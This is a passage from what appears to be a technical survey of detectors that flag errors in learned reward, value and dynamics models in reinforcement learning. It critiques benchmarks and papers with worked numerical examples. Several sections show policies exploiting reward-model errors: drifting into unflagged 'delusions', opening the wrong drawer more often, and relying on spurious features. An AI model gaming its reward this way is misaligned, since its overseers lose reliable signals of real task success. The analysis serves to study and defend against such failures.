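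*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that MOReL also assumes the reward is known, then analyses a variant that learns it. In the 0-to-10 example, stepping right always adds 1 to the position. Dynamics models trained on positions 0 to 4 could learn this rule and agree all the way to position 10. The detector would then mark the whole line as known, and the agent would walk into the delusion. A designer with a learned reward therefore needs a second detector for the reward itself.

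*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps MOReL's halt state, ending imagined runs at unknown state-action pairs, but gives a reward of zero from then on instead of a large negative reward. Ending a run this way discourages the agent only if continuing is worth more than zero.

### Comparing uncertainty with actual error

A simulator can supply the true next state, so researchers can check whether a dynamics model is uncertain where it is wrong. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu et al., 2021) compared several uncertainty penalties this way, using the states and actions that policies reach inside the learned model. In an imagined run of a hopping robot, the plain variance of the ensemble followed the true error most closely. Across the paper's tests, uncertainty correlated better with the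 error of the dynamics model than with distance from the training data.

This is some of the best evidence that a detector can find wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar inputs. But it concerns errors in the predicted next state, not in the predicted value. An error of a centimetre in the predicted position of a robot's foot rarely matters for future reward, unless the foot is at the edge of a drop. The ensembles also gave no information about errors in a learned reward.

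Later papers still use such penalties, and the accuracy of the penalties remains a concern. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often lead to worse performance and policies that generalise poorly. Its method treats the dynamics model as a random variable and includes uncertainty about it in the objective the policy maximises, instead of adding a separate penalty to each prediction.

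### Telling harmful unfamiliar actions from useful ones

All these guards penalise unfamiliar actions, good or bad. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish good unfamiliar actions from bad ones with a method called DOSER.

DOSER's detector uses two diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. One is trained on the recorded actions in each state and the other on the recorded states. To test an action, DOSER adds noise to it, removes the noise with the action model, and measures the distance between the result and the original. It classifies the action as unfamiliar if this distance exceeds a threshold, which is set between the 60th and 99th percentile of the distances on the training data, depending on the task.

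For each unfamiliar action, a dynamics model predicts the next state. If that state is also unfamiliar, DOSER counts the action as harmful. It does the same if the state is familiar but has a lower value than the state reached by the best familiar action. It then pushes the action's value towards Q_min. Any other unfamiliar action counts as useful, and its value moves towards

η(Q(s, a*) + V(s′) − V(s*))

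Here a* is the best of ten familiar actions, s* is the state it leads to, s′ is the state the unfamiliar action leads to, and V is the predicted value of a state. The weight η is 0.9.

This formula leaves out the immediate reward of the unfamiliar action. Suppose the best familiar action has a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 10, while an unfamiliar action has a reward of −5 and leads to a state worth 12. With γ = 0.9, the actions' true values are 9 and −5 + 10.8 = 5.8. DOSER's target for the unfamiliar action is 0.9 × (9 + 12 − 10) = 9.9, so the agent would prefer the worse action.

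Multiplying by η also brings back the sign problem. If the best familiar action is worth −100 and an unfamiliar one leads to an equally good state, the target for the unfamiliar one is −90. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the values, but only when the familiar action's value is at least zero. Their convergence proof treats V(s′) − V(s*) as fixed, although the algorithm computes it from values that change during training.

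The detector works well as a test of familiarity. Wang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to 5,000 recorded actions and set the threshold at the 99th percentile.

| Scale of the noise | AUROC | Altered actions flagged | Recorded actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.964 | 58.2% | 0.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.998 | 96.6% | 0.9% |
| 5.0 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.9% |

At the smallest noise level, the detector's AUROC is excellent, but at its working threshold it misses more than 40% of the altered actions. Slightly unfamiliar actions are also the ones a policy is most likely to try first.

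In a simpler test on a line, Wang and colleagues criticise an ensemble of dynamics models for classifying many unfamiliar actions as familiar. They attribute this to the ensemble's failure to separate lack of data from randomness. But the models may have agreed on these actions because they predicted the results correctly. The actions are step sizes, so if the next position is just the old one plus the step, the models could learn this rule and apply it to unfamiliar steps. A test that counts every unfamiliar action classified as familiar as an error can't distinguish this from a real failure.

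Sorting unfamiliar actions into harmful and useful ones improved DOSER's policies slightly. Its average score over nine D4RL datasets was 91.6 when it penalised all unfamiliar actions equally, 92.1 when it penalised only the harmful ones, and 93.2 when it also raised the values of the useful ones. On the same datasets, SVR's published results average 91.4, and the best earlier method in the comparison averages 93.0.

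The sorting depends on how well the dynamics model is trained. When Wang and colleagues used a model that had received only a fraction of its training, performance fell, on one dataset to below that of the version with no sorting. They also tried treating an action as harmful whenever five dynamics models disagreed about the next state. This affected fewer than 5% of actions and brought no noticeable improvement.

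The paper shows that the value predictor gives the useful actions higher values than the harmful ones, and presents this as evidence that the first group is useful. But DOSER trains the predictor to assign values this way. A real test would be to run a sample of both kinds in the simulator and compare the rewards that follow.

### When a familiar state has the wrong value

A state's value depends on the policy that acts from then on, so a predictor can be wrong about a state that its training data covers thoroughly. In chess, a position may be winning for a grandmaster and losing for a beginner. A predictor trained on grandmasters' games would be accurate for grandmasters but far too optimistic for the beginner, and no support test would flag the position.

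Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, measured this effect in language models. A process reward model scores a partly written solution by the probability that continuing it will lead to a correct answer. Despite the name, it is a value predictor. Its training labels come from letting some policy π₁ finish each partial solution many times and counting the successes. If a different policy π₂ does the finishing later, the error in the prediction r splits into two parts:

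r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the true success rates of the two policies. Qiao and colleagues call the first part PRM (model) uncertainty and the second policy uncertainty. Suppose π₁ completes a partial solution correctly 80% of the time and π₂ 30%. A model that predicts 0.8 has no error of the first kind, but its prediction is 0.5 too high for π₂.

To isolate the first part, they tested a process reward model on new problems with labels from the original source. Its errors centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem but were much larger for a kind of geometry problem left out of training. They then had a weak model with 2 billion parameters finish each solution 16 times. The predictions were too high on average even for familiar kinds of problem, and the bias was larger for unfamiliar ones. The result on familiar problems is cleaner evidence of the second part, because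 errors on unfamiliar problems combine both parts.

Their remedy, BayesianPRM, trains several reward heads on one language model. For each partial solution, a small network predicts which heads are reliable and gives them more weight. A second step shifts weight towards the heads with lower predictions, like the adversary in Hahami and colleagues' formula. The table shows averages over four benchmarks, with an 8-billion-parameter model finishing the solutions.

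| Measure | Standard model | BayesianPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.209 | 0.173 |
| Part of that error due to overestimates | 0.195 | 0.148 |
| Accuracy when picking the best of 16 answers | 55.0% | 56.5% |

Overestimates made up about 93% of the standard model's squared error and still about 85% of BayesianPRM's. Overestimation may persist partly because all the heads learn from the same labels, so their disagreement carries no information about how much weaker the new policy is.

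In control, a frozen value predictor can become inaccurate when a designer changes the policy, and adding a detector changes the policy too. For example, the values predicted for a racing driver approaching a bend would be too high if a new guard forced the driver to brake. Retraining the predictor along with the policy reduces this error.

A designer can directly measure the gap between predicted and actual outcomes by running the current policy several times from familiar states and averaging the results. Sixteen runs from a state with a 50% success rate give a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so the comparison needs many states or many runs. In offline learning, the designer can't make this comparison until the policy is allowed to act.

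## Testing a detector in control tasks

Most published tests of detectors in control tasks check whether the detector reacts to a deliberate fault in a simulator. The tester trains a policy, fits the detector to recordings of normal episodes, and then injects a fault, such as a noisy sensor or a stuck engine, partway through new episodes. The tester counts every step after the fault begins as bad and normal steps as good.

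### Comparing a faulty run with a clean twin

Comparing a detector's scores after a fault with its scores before the fault in the same episode is misleading, because many detector scores drift during an episode even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a score equals the step number, and the fault begins at step 166 of 500. Every step from then on scores higher than every earlier step, so the AUROC is 1, although the score contains no information about the fault.

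*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses matched-time evaluation so that a detector can't do well just by tracking the step number. It pairs each faulty episode with a clean twin run from the same random seed, and compares the scores after the fault begins with the twin's scores over the same steps. A score that is simply the step number then has identical values in both groups, so its AUROC is 0.5.

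The correction made the biggest difference to a detector based on Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly two similar trajectories move apart. Its AUROC was 0.90 with the before-and-after comparison and 0.54 with clean twins. In clean episodes, it separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.81, so it was mostly detecting the passage of time. Drift can also make a detector look worse than it is. Kernel density scores, for example, tended to fall during clean episodes, with an AUROC of 0.38 on the same check.

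Matched-time evaluation does not remove all the effects of drift, because it pools the scores from all the later steps before computing the AUROC. Suppose a clean score rises steadily from 100 to 300 over those steps and the fault adds 10 to each score. Every faulty score is higher than its clean twin's score at the same step, but the AUROC is only about 0.55, because many late clean scores are higher than early faulty ones. Subtracting the average clean score at each timestep would fix this.

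The twins can also end up in quite different situations. If the fault acts on the live simulator, one craft may still be falling at a step when its twin has already landed. Detecting any later consequence of the fault then counts as detecting the fault.

### Eight detectors on LunarLander

Mittag and colleagues demonstrated their benchmark in July 2026 on LunarLander, a simple game in which the agent fires engines to land a small craft. The state consists of eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt. They fitted eight detectors to 30 clean episodes and tested them on nine kinds of fault, with 20 episodes of each. They created five kinds by editing a recording to add noise, missing values, shuffled readings, a sudden shift or a delay, and the other four by changing the engine controls or the physics during live play.

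The table shows averages over the nine faults. The delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm, or 334, the maximum, if the detector never fires.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Alarm delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics-model error | 0.874 | 37.8% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 132 |
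| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74.2% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 80.6% | 146 |

The dynamics-model detector, which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an ensemble of networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network samples several possible next states, and the score is the squared distance between the actual next state and the closest sample. Ensemble disagreement also uses several models but compares their predictions only with each other. The time-series detector calculates statistics such as the average and spread over a short window, and the cumulative sum adds up deviations from normal over time.

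Performance varied widely between faults, which the averages don't show. For noise, missing values and shuffled readings, the best detector had an AUROC of at least 0.998. For delayed observations, the best AUROC was only 0.697. A delayed reading is a normal state that arrives up to ten steps late, so a detector that looks at one state at a time has nothing abnormal to detect.

The hardest fault to detect changed how far the craft moved, but only on steps when the agent fired the main engine. The best AUROC for this fault was 0.636. The labels may partly explain the low score, because they mark every step after the fault begins as bad, including steps when the main engine is off. If the engine fires on 30% of steps, a detector that identifies every altered movement but can't tell the remaining steps from clean ones has an AUROC of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

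A detector's score also depends on the size of the fault, so a tester can make a detector look poor or excellent by choosing that size. When Mittag and colleagues scaled the craft's movements on every step, the AUROC of the dynamics-model detector rose from 0.608 for the smallest change to 0.927 for the largest.

The best-ranked detector took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out clean data, whereas most other detectors used a high percentile. Faulty steps usually scored above their clean counterparts but stayed below that maximum until late in the episode, so the delay reflects the threshold rule more than the score. For the scaled movements, the time-series detector ranked steps almost as well (AUROC 0.899 against 0.927) and raised its alarm after 27 steps instead of 297.

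### A larger test with a surprising control

Results from a single game with a single policy are weak evidence for ranking detectors. A follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), compared fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The environments included simulated walking robots and a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout. To avoid choosing convenient fault sizes, the team measured how much each fault altered the data and fixed five sizes before running any detector.

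Their own detector, ACTI, trains one network to predict the next state and another to reconstruct the previous one. At each step, it subtracts one model's log-likelihood from the other's and measures how far the difference is from its usual value at that timestep in clean episodes. The final score is the average of these deviations over the last 20 steps. Some transitions are hard to predict in either direction, and the subtraction was meant to cancel out that difficulty.

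ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, and a false positive rate of 12.8% at a true positive rate of 95%. The dynamics-model detector scored 0.917 and 22.0%. These averages cover only the four faults whose size the team could control in all six environments: noise, missing values, a sudden shift in the readings, and stuck controls. They exclude the two hardest LunarLander faults. In the two environments where the team could test delayed observations, ACTI's AUROC was only about 0.68.

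Mittag and colleagues also built a version of ACTI without the backward model, and it worked just as well. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher, a difference well within chance. It also raised alarms about two steps sooner and did significantly better on a measure of precision. They recommend this simpler version, and write that without this control they would have credited their result to the wrong mechanism.

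Most of the gain came from more ordinary choices. For medium-sized faults, averaging the score over 20 steps instead of using a single step raised the AUROC by 0.040, and correcting for the usual score at each timestep added 0.009. Giving the models the agent's action added 0.010 across all fault sizes. Averaging should help almost any noisy score if the fault persists, so much of ACTI's lead over the dynamics-model detector may come from averaging.

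The evaluation method changed the conclusions as well. In a pilot that used one policy and before-and-after comparisons, including the action appeared to add 0.09, nine times as much. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI, also separated early from late steps in episodes with no fault.

Nearly all the detectors in this study used the 95th percentile of clean scores as their threshold. The average delay was 12.5 steps for the dynamics-model detector and 11.1 for ACTI. These delays are less impressive when compared with chance, since a detector that fires at random on 5% of steps raises its first alarm after an average of 19 steps, whether or not there is a fault. On LunarLander, the cumulative sum was the fastest detector for the main-engine fault, even though its AUROC of 0.470 was below chance. A tester should therefore report the delay on the clean twins next to the delay on the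 faulty runs.

### Why the ranking changes with the fault

The LunarLander results suggest that each detector works best on faults that disturb the quantity it measures.

| What the fault disturbs | Faults in the LunarLander test | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Which states occur | Shifted readings, stuck engine | Kernel density |
| The pattern over several steps | Noise, missing values, shuffled readings | Time-series features |
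| How one state leads to the next | Scaled movement, gradual drift | Dynamics-model error |

A test built from one of these groups will favour one kind of detector. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) argued that earlier benchmarks mostly used faults that were either independent from one step to the next, such as random noise, or constant, such as a change in gravity. Many real faults persist and vary over time. A smudge on a camera lens, for example, causes similar errors in a long series of images.

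To imitate this, they trained agents with random noise present. At some point in each test episode, the noise became correlated, so that each value depended on the value one or two steps earlier. The size of the noise was meant to stay the same. The dynamics-model detector performed close to chance, with average AUROCs of 0.51 for a pure noise signal, 0.59 for noise in the agent's observations and 0.57 for noise in the underlying state.

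Suppose, for example, that the noise on a sensor is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently at each step. A single reading that is too high by 1 is normal in the model's training data. Ten such readings in a row would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries, but a detector that scores each step separately misses the run.

Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER to detect such patterns. It takes the last ten states and computes many statistics for each state variable, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It then uses isolation forests, which split the data at random and count how many splits it takes to separate a point from the rest. Unusual points need fewer splits. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of the 32 correlated-noise tests.

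On faults from an older benchmark, such as added force or altered body mass, DEXTER did better on nine of the ten minor faults, and the dynamics-model detector did better on nine of the ten severe ones. DEXTER's advantage on minor faults did not carry over to the six-environment study, where the dynamics-model detector had an AUROC of 0.827 on the smallest faults and DEXTER had 0.780.

Nasvytis and colleagues compared steps before and after the change in the same episode, so drift in the scores over the episode could have affected their results. Drift probably doesn't explain the dynamics model's poor result. That detector's scores tended to rise during clean episodes on LunarLander, and a similar rise in this comparison would have made it look better.

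### What the error rates mean in use

When bad states are rare, most alarms will be false even with a false positive rate of 12.8%. Suppose 1% of states are bad and a detector matches ACTI's average rates. Out of 10,000 steps, 100 are bad, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 12.8% of the 9,900 good steps, or about 1,267. Only 95 of the 1,362 alarms, or 7%, are real. If a robot asked a person for help at every alarm, about 13 of every 14 requests would be unnecessary.

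At the dynamics-model detector's average false positive rate on LunarLander, 37.8%, only 2.5% of the alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the rate would have to be just under 1%.

The result also depends heavily on how common bad states are. The table uses the same detection and false alarm rates throughout.

| Share of states that are bad | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
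| 1% | 7% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 88% |

Matched-time test sets contain equal numbers of faulty and clean steps, so any precision measured on them applies to the last row. For a reward model, the share of bad states can change during a single training run. It may start small and then grow quickly when the policy finds a delusion. A detector whose alarms are mostly false early in training could therefore become quite informative later, even if its error rates don't change.

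In practice, the designer may not be able to choose this operating point. Mittag and colleagues found the threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps using the scores of those steps, which a designer with only clean data doesn't have.

### An injected fault is not a wrong reward

These benchmarks label the steps that follow a fault. They don't include a learned reward model, so they can't show whether a detector finds wrong reward predictions. A stuck engine may cause a crash, but a reward model trained on plenty of crashes will score the crash correctly. The predicted reward can also be badly wrong when there is no fault. For example, Xu and Denil's robot arm learned to hide the objects from a camera that was working normally.

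None of the fifteen detectors in the follow-up takes the reward as input, so their scores stayed the same when Mittag and colleagues changed only the rewards. A separate detector that receives the rewards reached an AUROC of 0.96 for the largest reward change.

The top detector on LunarLander would be useless in the 0-to-10 example because a dynamics model can predict every step there perfectly. The prediction error would be zero everywhere, so the detector's AUROC for wrong rewards would be 0.5. These benchmarks change the world and keep the policy fixed, which is the reverse of what happens when an agent exploits a reward model.

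This method is also hard to apply to a learned reward model because the agent never observes the true reward. With a dynamics model, the agent observes the actual next state one step after the prediction, so the detector can measure the error directly. For a learned reward, the designer has to rely on indirect signals such as ensemble disagreement, which did much worse than dynamics-model error on LunarLander.

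An older benchmark, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), came a little closer to measuring errors that matter. It altered three simple tasks and kept only the altered versions in which the trained policy failed. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, it varied gravity, masses, pole length and force. One of the detectors it tested was the spread of an ensemble's predicted values, which a designer might use to guard a value predictor. But it tested only whether the spread could reveal an altered environment, not whether it could reveal a wrong value.

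They also reported each method's best result over the altered versions. In CartPole, the ensemble's best AUROC was 0.993, with the pole four times its normal length. The team started with 90 altered versions and discarded those where the policy still worked, so the best result is weak evidence of how the detector would do on a typical one. In Pendulum, the ensemble's best result was only 0.619.

Guérin and colleagues judge an input by whether the model makes a mistake on it. The same input can therefore be bad for one model and fine for another, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* explains. For classifiers, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* labels an input bad whenever the predicted class is wrong. A reward model predicts a number, which is nearly always slightly off, so the tester must also decide how large an error must be to count.

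### Measuring errors in the reward

A simulator with a known reward can provide such labels. The tester trains a reward model on a limited sample of states, lets a policy train on the learned reward, and records the true reward without showing it to the policy or the detector. A prediction counts as an overestimate if

predicted reward − true reward > τ

where τ is the tolerance. If two predictions are both within τ of the truth, the model can't rank the states wrongly when their true rewards differ by more than 2τ. The tester can therefore set τ to half the smallest difference in reward that matters for the task. Because that choice is partly a matter of judgement, it is worth repeating the analysis with several values.

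A test should report the miss rate for overestimates separately. If a test contains 450 underestimates and 50 overestimates, a detector that flags every underestimate and no overestimates finds 90% of the errors but misses all the errors that a policy would exploit.

### Putting the two rewards on the same scale

A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero and scale, so the tester has to convert its predictions to the true reward's scale before measuring errors, for example by finding the a and b that make a × prediction + b closest to the true reward. This fit should use held-out states of the same kind as the labelled ones, because using all the test states would let the errors distort the scale.

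In the 0-to-10 example, a least-squares fit to all eleven positions has a slope of −0.18, which reverses the reward model's ranking of the positions. The converted prediction at position 10 is 0.45, close to the true reward of 0, so the worst delusion looks fairly accurate. At position 5, the converted prediction is 1.36 instead of 5, so the agent's best option appears to have the largest error. Fitting only to positions 0 to 4 leaves the predictions unchanged and gives the right labels.

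Shaping is harder to remove. A learned reward may differ from the true one only by a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a function of the state. Many of its predictions may then be off by more than the tolerance, even though the best policy is the same.

Gleave and colleagues proposed a way to cancel shaping in 2020, called EPIC. It averages rewards over pairs of states drawn independently, many of which could never follow one another. Asking a learned reward model about a robot that teleports across a room gives an arbitrary answer. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replaced these pairs with transitions that are at least approximately possible. Their method, DARD, first transforms each reward function R:

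C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

A is a random action, S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is a state that could follow s′. If R is a pure shaping term, the γΦ(s′) and −Φ(s) in the first part cancel with matching terms in the average, and the rest of the average cancels too, leaving zero. The last term can still pair states that don't quite follow one another, but these pairs are much closer to real transitions than EPIC's.

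DARD then computes the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over a sample of transitions and reports the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 if the rewards agree up to scale and a constant, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. The table shows each reward's distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000 and measured on transitions from random actions. The last column gives the true return of a policy trained on each reward.

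| Reward function | DARD | EPIC | Policy's true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on possible transitions, noise on impossible ones | 0 | 529 | 83.4 |
| Learned from numerical rewards | 49.7 | 182 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 63.5 | 165 | 32.8 |

EPIC rated the reward learned from comparisons as closer to the true reward than the one learned from numbers, although the comparison-based reward led to a much worse policy. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly. In the first row, errors on impossible transitions had no effect on the policy, so these transitions don't belong in a test. If they were included, a detector could also score very well by flagging states that no agent will ever reach.

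DARD's distances are less informative about the amount of damage. The distance rose from 49.7 to 63.5 while the return fell from 82.3 to 32.8. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison. This often happens in robot tasks with very short timesteps.

DARD gives one number for a whole reward function, while a detector test needs a label for each state or transition. A tester could apply DARD's transformation to the true and learned rewards, match their scales, and compare them one transition at a time. Shaping would not affect these labels, but they would be less precise because each transformed reward also depends on predictions for neighbouring transitions. If the true reward has no shaping and the reward model learned from direct ratings, the plain difference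 between the two rewards is simpler and probably better.

### Choosing states and baselines

The test states should come from policies saved at several stages of training, because each stage produces different errors. Pooling the stages creates the same problem as comparing early and late steps in an episode. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 states from an early policy, of which 1% are overestimates, and 1,000 from a late policy, of which 50% are. A detector that scores every early state 0 and every late state 1 can't find errors within either group, but its pooled AUROC is 0.82. The tester should therefore compute the AUROC separately for each stage.

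The simplest baseline uses the predicted reward as the detector's score. Overestimates tend to have high predicted rewards, so this baseline may do well. In the 0-to-10 example, it has an AUROC of 1, the same as distance to the nearest label. In the mislabelled variant, it scores 28/30, or 0.93, slightly better than the 0.90 for distance. But flagging every high reward would stop the agent from learning anything useful. A detector has to separate overestimates from accurate predictions of about the same reward, so the tester should compare states with similar predicted rewards.

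Another useful control removes the part of the detector that is supposed to make it work, as Mittag and colleagues did with the backward model. For a PU classifier, the control could be a classifier of the same size that treats all the agent's states as negative. For an ensemble, it could be the novelty score from a single network about as large as the whole ensemble.

The number of independent errors limits how precise the results can be. If the reward model overestimates the reward in 1% of 10,000 states and the detector catches 95 of those 100 errors, the standard error of its detection rate is about 2 percentage points, assuming the errors are independent. But if all 100 come from one episode in which a robot stood still, they effectively count as one error. Mittag and colleagues handled a similar problem by treating each separately trained policy as a single observation. A test of reward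 errors should do the same and retrain the reward model each time, since a new model may be wrong about different states.

None of the control benchmarks described here scores detectors in this way. Xu and Denil came closest with their reward errors on the lifting task. Their simulator supplied the true reward for every state, so they would have needed only a tolerance for reward error and the detector's recorded outputs to count misses and false alarms.

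## Errors that detectors miss once a policy is trained against the reward

A detector's error rates on a fixed set of states are a poor guide to its performance during training. A static test counts every delusion equally, but during training the policy maximises the guarded reward, which is the predicted reward after the detector lowers it at flagged states. The policy therefore moves towards states that are overrated and unflagged.

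Suppose an agent can reach 1,000 delusions and the detector catches 95% of them. The other 50 keep their inflated rewards. If any of those 50 has a higher predicted reward than the best genuine outcome, a perfect optimiser ends up in a delusion, as it would with no detector. Raising the catch rate to 99% still leaves ten delusions, any one of which could cause the same failure.

Training usually stops short of perfect optimisation, which is why a leaky detector still has some value. With a KL penalty of strength β, which discourages the policy from moving away from its initial behaviour, the best possible policy is

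π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β)

Here τ is a whole episode or response, π₀(τ) is the probability that the initial policy produces it, and r(τ) is its reward. Suppose the initial policy ends up in a delusion 1% of the time, split equally among the 1,000 delusions. Every delusion has a predicted reward of 10, everything else has a reward of 5, and a flag sets the reward to zero. The table shows how often the trained policy ends up in a delusion.

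| β | No detector | Detector that catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 60% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 92% |

The detector works well under weak optimisation and hardly at all under strong optimisation. Catching 95% of the 1,000 delusions has about the same effect as lowering the reward of all of them by β ln 20, or roughly 3β. At β = 0.5 that is only 1.5 points, while the delusions lead by 5 points. A real training run might never try some of the 50 delusions the detector misses, but it can also discover behaviour that the initial policy practically never produced.

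### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A reward model can fit its labels while relying on the wrong feature, and a familiarity test won't flag the error because the inputs are ordinary. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) looked for such features with saliency maps, which measure how much the prediction changes when each part of the input changes slightly. They trained their reward models on the true rewards from an expert's episodes, so noisy human ratings can't explain what they found.

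In one experiment, an agent on an 11 × 11 grid earns 1 for covering a goal block, which appears in one of two corners. The reward model receives pictures of the grid from before and after each move. The true rule needs both, because the earlier picture shows where the goal is and the later one shows whether the agent covers it. The saliency map showed that the model relied mainly on the later picture. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned the simpler rule of predicting 0 if a goal is visible and 1 otherwise. This rule matches the labels because the agent hides the goal by standing on it.

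They tested the guess with invented inputs. When they removed the goal, the model predicted about 1. When they added a second goal and the agent had just reached one of the two, it predicted about 0. With many goals, it predicted a large negative number.

The wrong rule did little harm in a new version of the task with goals in both corners. The model predicted a reward of about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less elsewhere. These predictions were wrong, but reaching a goal still had the highest predicted reward, and a policy trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. A detector that flagged every wrong prediction would have rejected a usable reward model. But if the grid had contained an object that removed all the goals, an agent trained on the same model would have gone straight to it and earned a true return of zero.

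The team found something similar in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward model relied mostly on the score display. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the model used the ball instead. Removing the display made the Seaquest predictions much noisier and left the Breakout predictions unchanged. The table lists the true returns of agents trained with and without the display.

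| Game and reward | Score shown | Score removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, true reward | 360.3 | 258.5 | −28% |
| Breakout, learned reward | 141.9 | 90.1 | −37% |
| Seaquest, true reward | 1,746 | 934 | −47% |
| Seaquest, learned reward | 712 | 540 | −24% |

With the learned rewards, the return fell by a larger share in Breakout, where the predictions had not changed. The table has no margins of error, so these differences may be partly chance, but they don't suggest that a disturbed reward model trains a worse policy. Michaud and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can show when predictions will change, but not whether the change matters for the policy. They also warn that the maps could create a false sense of security, because a reward model may have problems that the maps don't reveal.

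### When a failure rises along with success

In a more damaging case, from *CriticHack*, a drawer-opening robot opened the wrong drawer more often after training on Robometer's scores. A practitioner would probably not have noticed, since the success rate also rose and Robometer's overall accuracy looked good.

Luo and colleagues saw both rates rise in all five of their main training runs. Training with a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 percentage points. The team also ran the trained policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each reward. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. The rate was 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores and 10.0% after training on the simulator's completion signal.

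Their explanation uses the formula for π above, which implies that, under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is higher than the mean over all the initial policy's episodes. Wrong-drawer episodes can therefore become more common even if they score lower than successes. They only have to outscore the episodes they replace, most of which are failures in which the robot made little progress.

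We can check this roughly by giving every episode the mean score for its kind. We calculate the score for other failures from the overall mean of 0.32. The table uses β = 0.5, which makes the predicted share of other failures about right.

| Outcome | Mean score | Initial share | Predicted share | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.64 | 17.2% | 29.7% | 27.4% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14.1% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
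| Other failures | 0.18 | 68.7% | 47.3% | 47.6% |

Suppose a detector flags a share f of the wrong-drawer episodes and nothing else, and sets the reward of flagged episodes to zero. Wrong-drawer failures then have a mean reward of 0.61(1 − f), and the overall mean falls slightly. By the same rule, these failures stop becoming more common only if f is above about 55%. Even then, the unflagged ones score far above average, so the policy shifts towards the wrong-drawer episodes that the detector misses.

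Sometimes one outcome can become more common only by replacing another. In a stacking task, the robot had to put a red cube on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so decoy stacks replaced target stacks. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that decoy stacks would increase only where they scored higher than target stacks. This was true in one arrangement, where decoy stacks had a mean score of 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, and decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two arrangements, decoy stacks fell to zero.

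If the reward model gives its highest scores to failures, strong optimisation eventually shifts the policy from real successes to those failures, and the success rate falls. This happened in two drawer runs in which the policy could choose only among 24 fixed sequences of random noise.

The designer can also use the rule as a check before training. The designer runs the initial policy once, labels each episode by kind, scores them all, and compares the mean score of each kind of failure with that of the episodes it could replace. This took 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for a training run. The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven the team made the prediction before training. However, the designer must think of a failure in advance to label it. Nine studies on two tasks are also a small sample, and training can produce new behaviour that the initial policy's episodes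 don't contain.

For these tasks, Luo and colleagues found a repair that needs no labels. After each simulated episode, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the images again, and scored them with the same Robometer. The initial policy's wrong-drawer episodes then scored 0.19 on average, below the mean of 0.27 for all its episodes. Training on these scores raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as training with the completion signal. A simpler guard, which gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed because successful episodes often nudged the other drawers. Weaker optimisation slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures but didn't stop it.

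### Gaps in the labels that normal training hides

When a reward model and a policy train together, the policy's good performance is weak evidence that the reward model is good. The policy may never visit the states where the model is wrong, or the reward may have pushed it away from them earlier in training. Training Atari agents from scratch on a frozen reward exposed errors of this kind.

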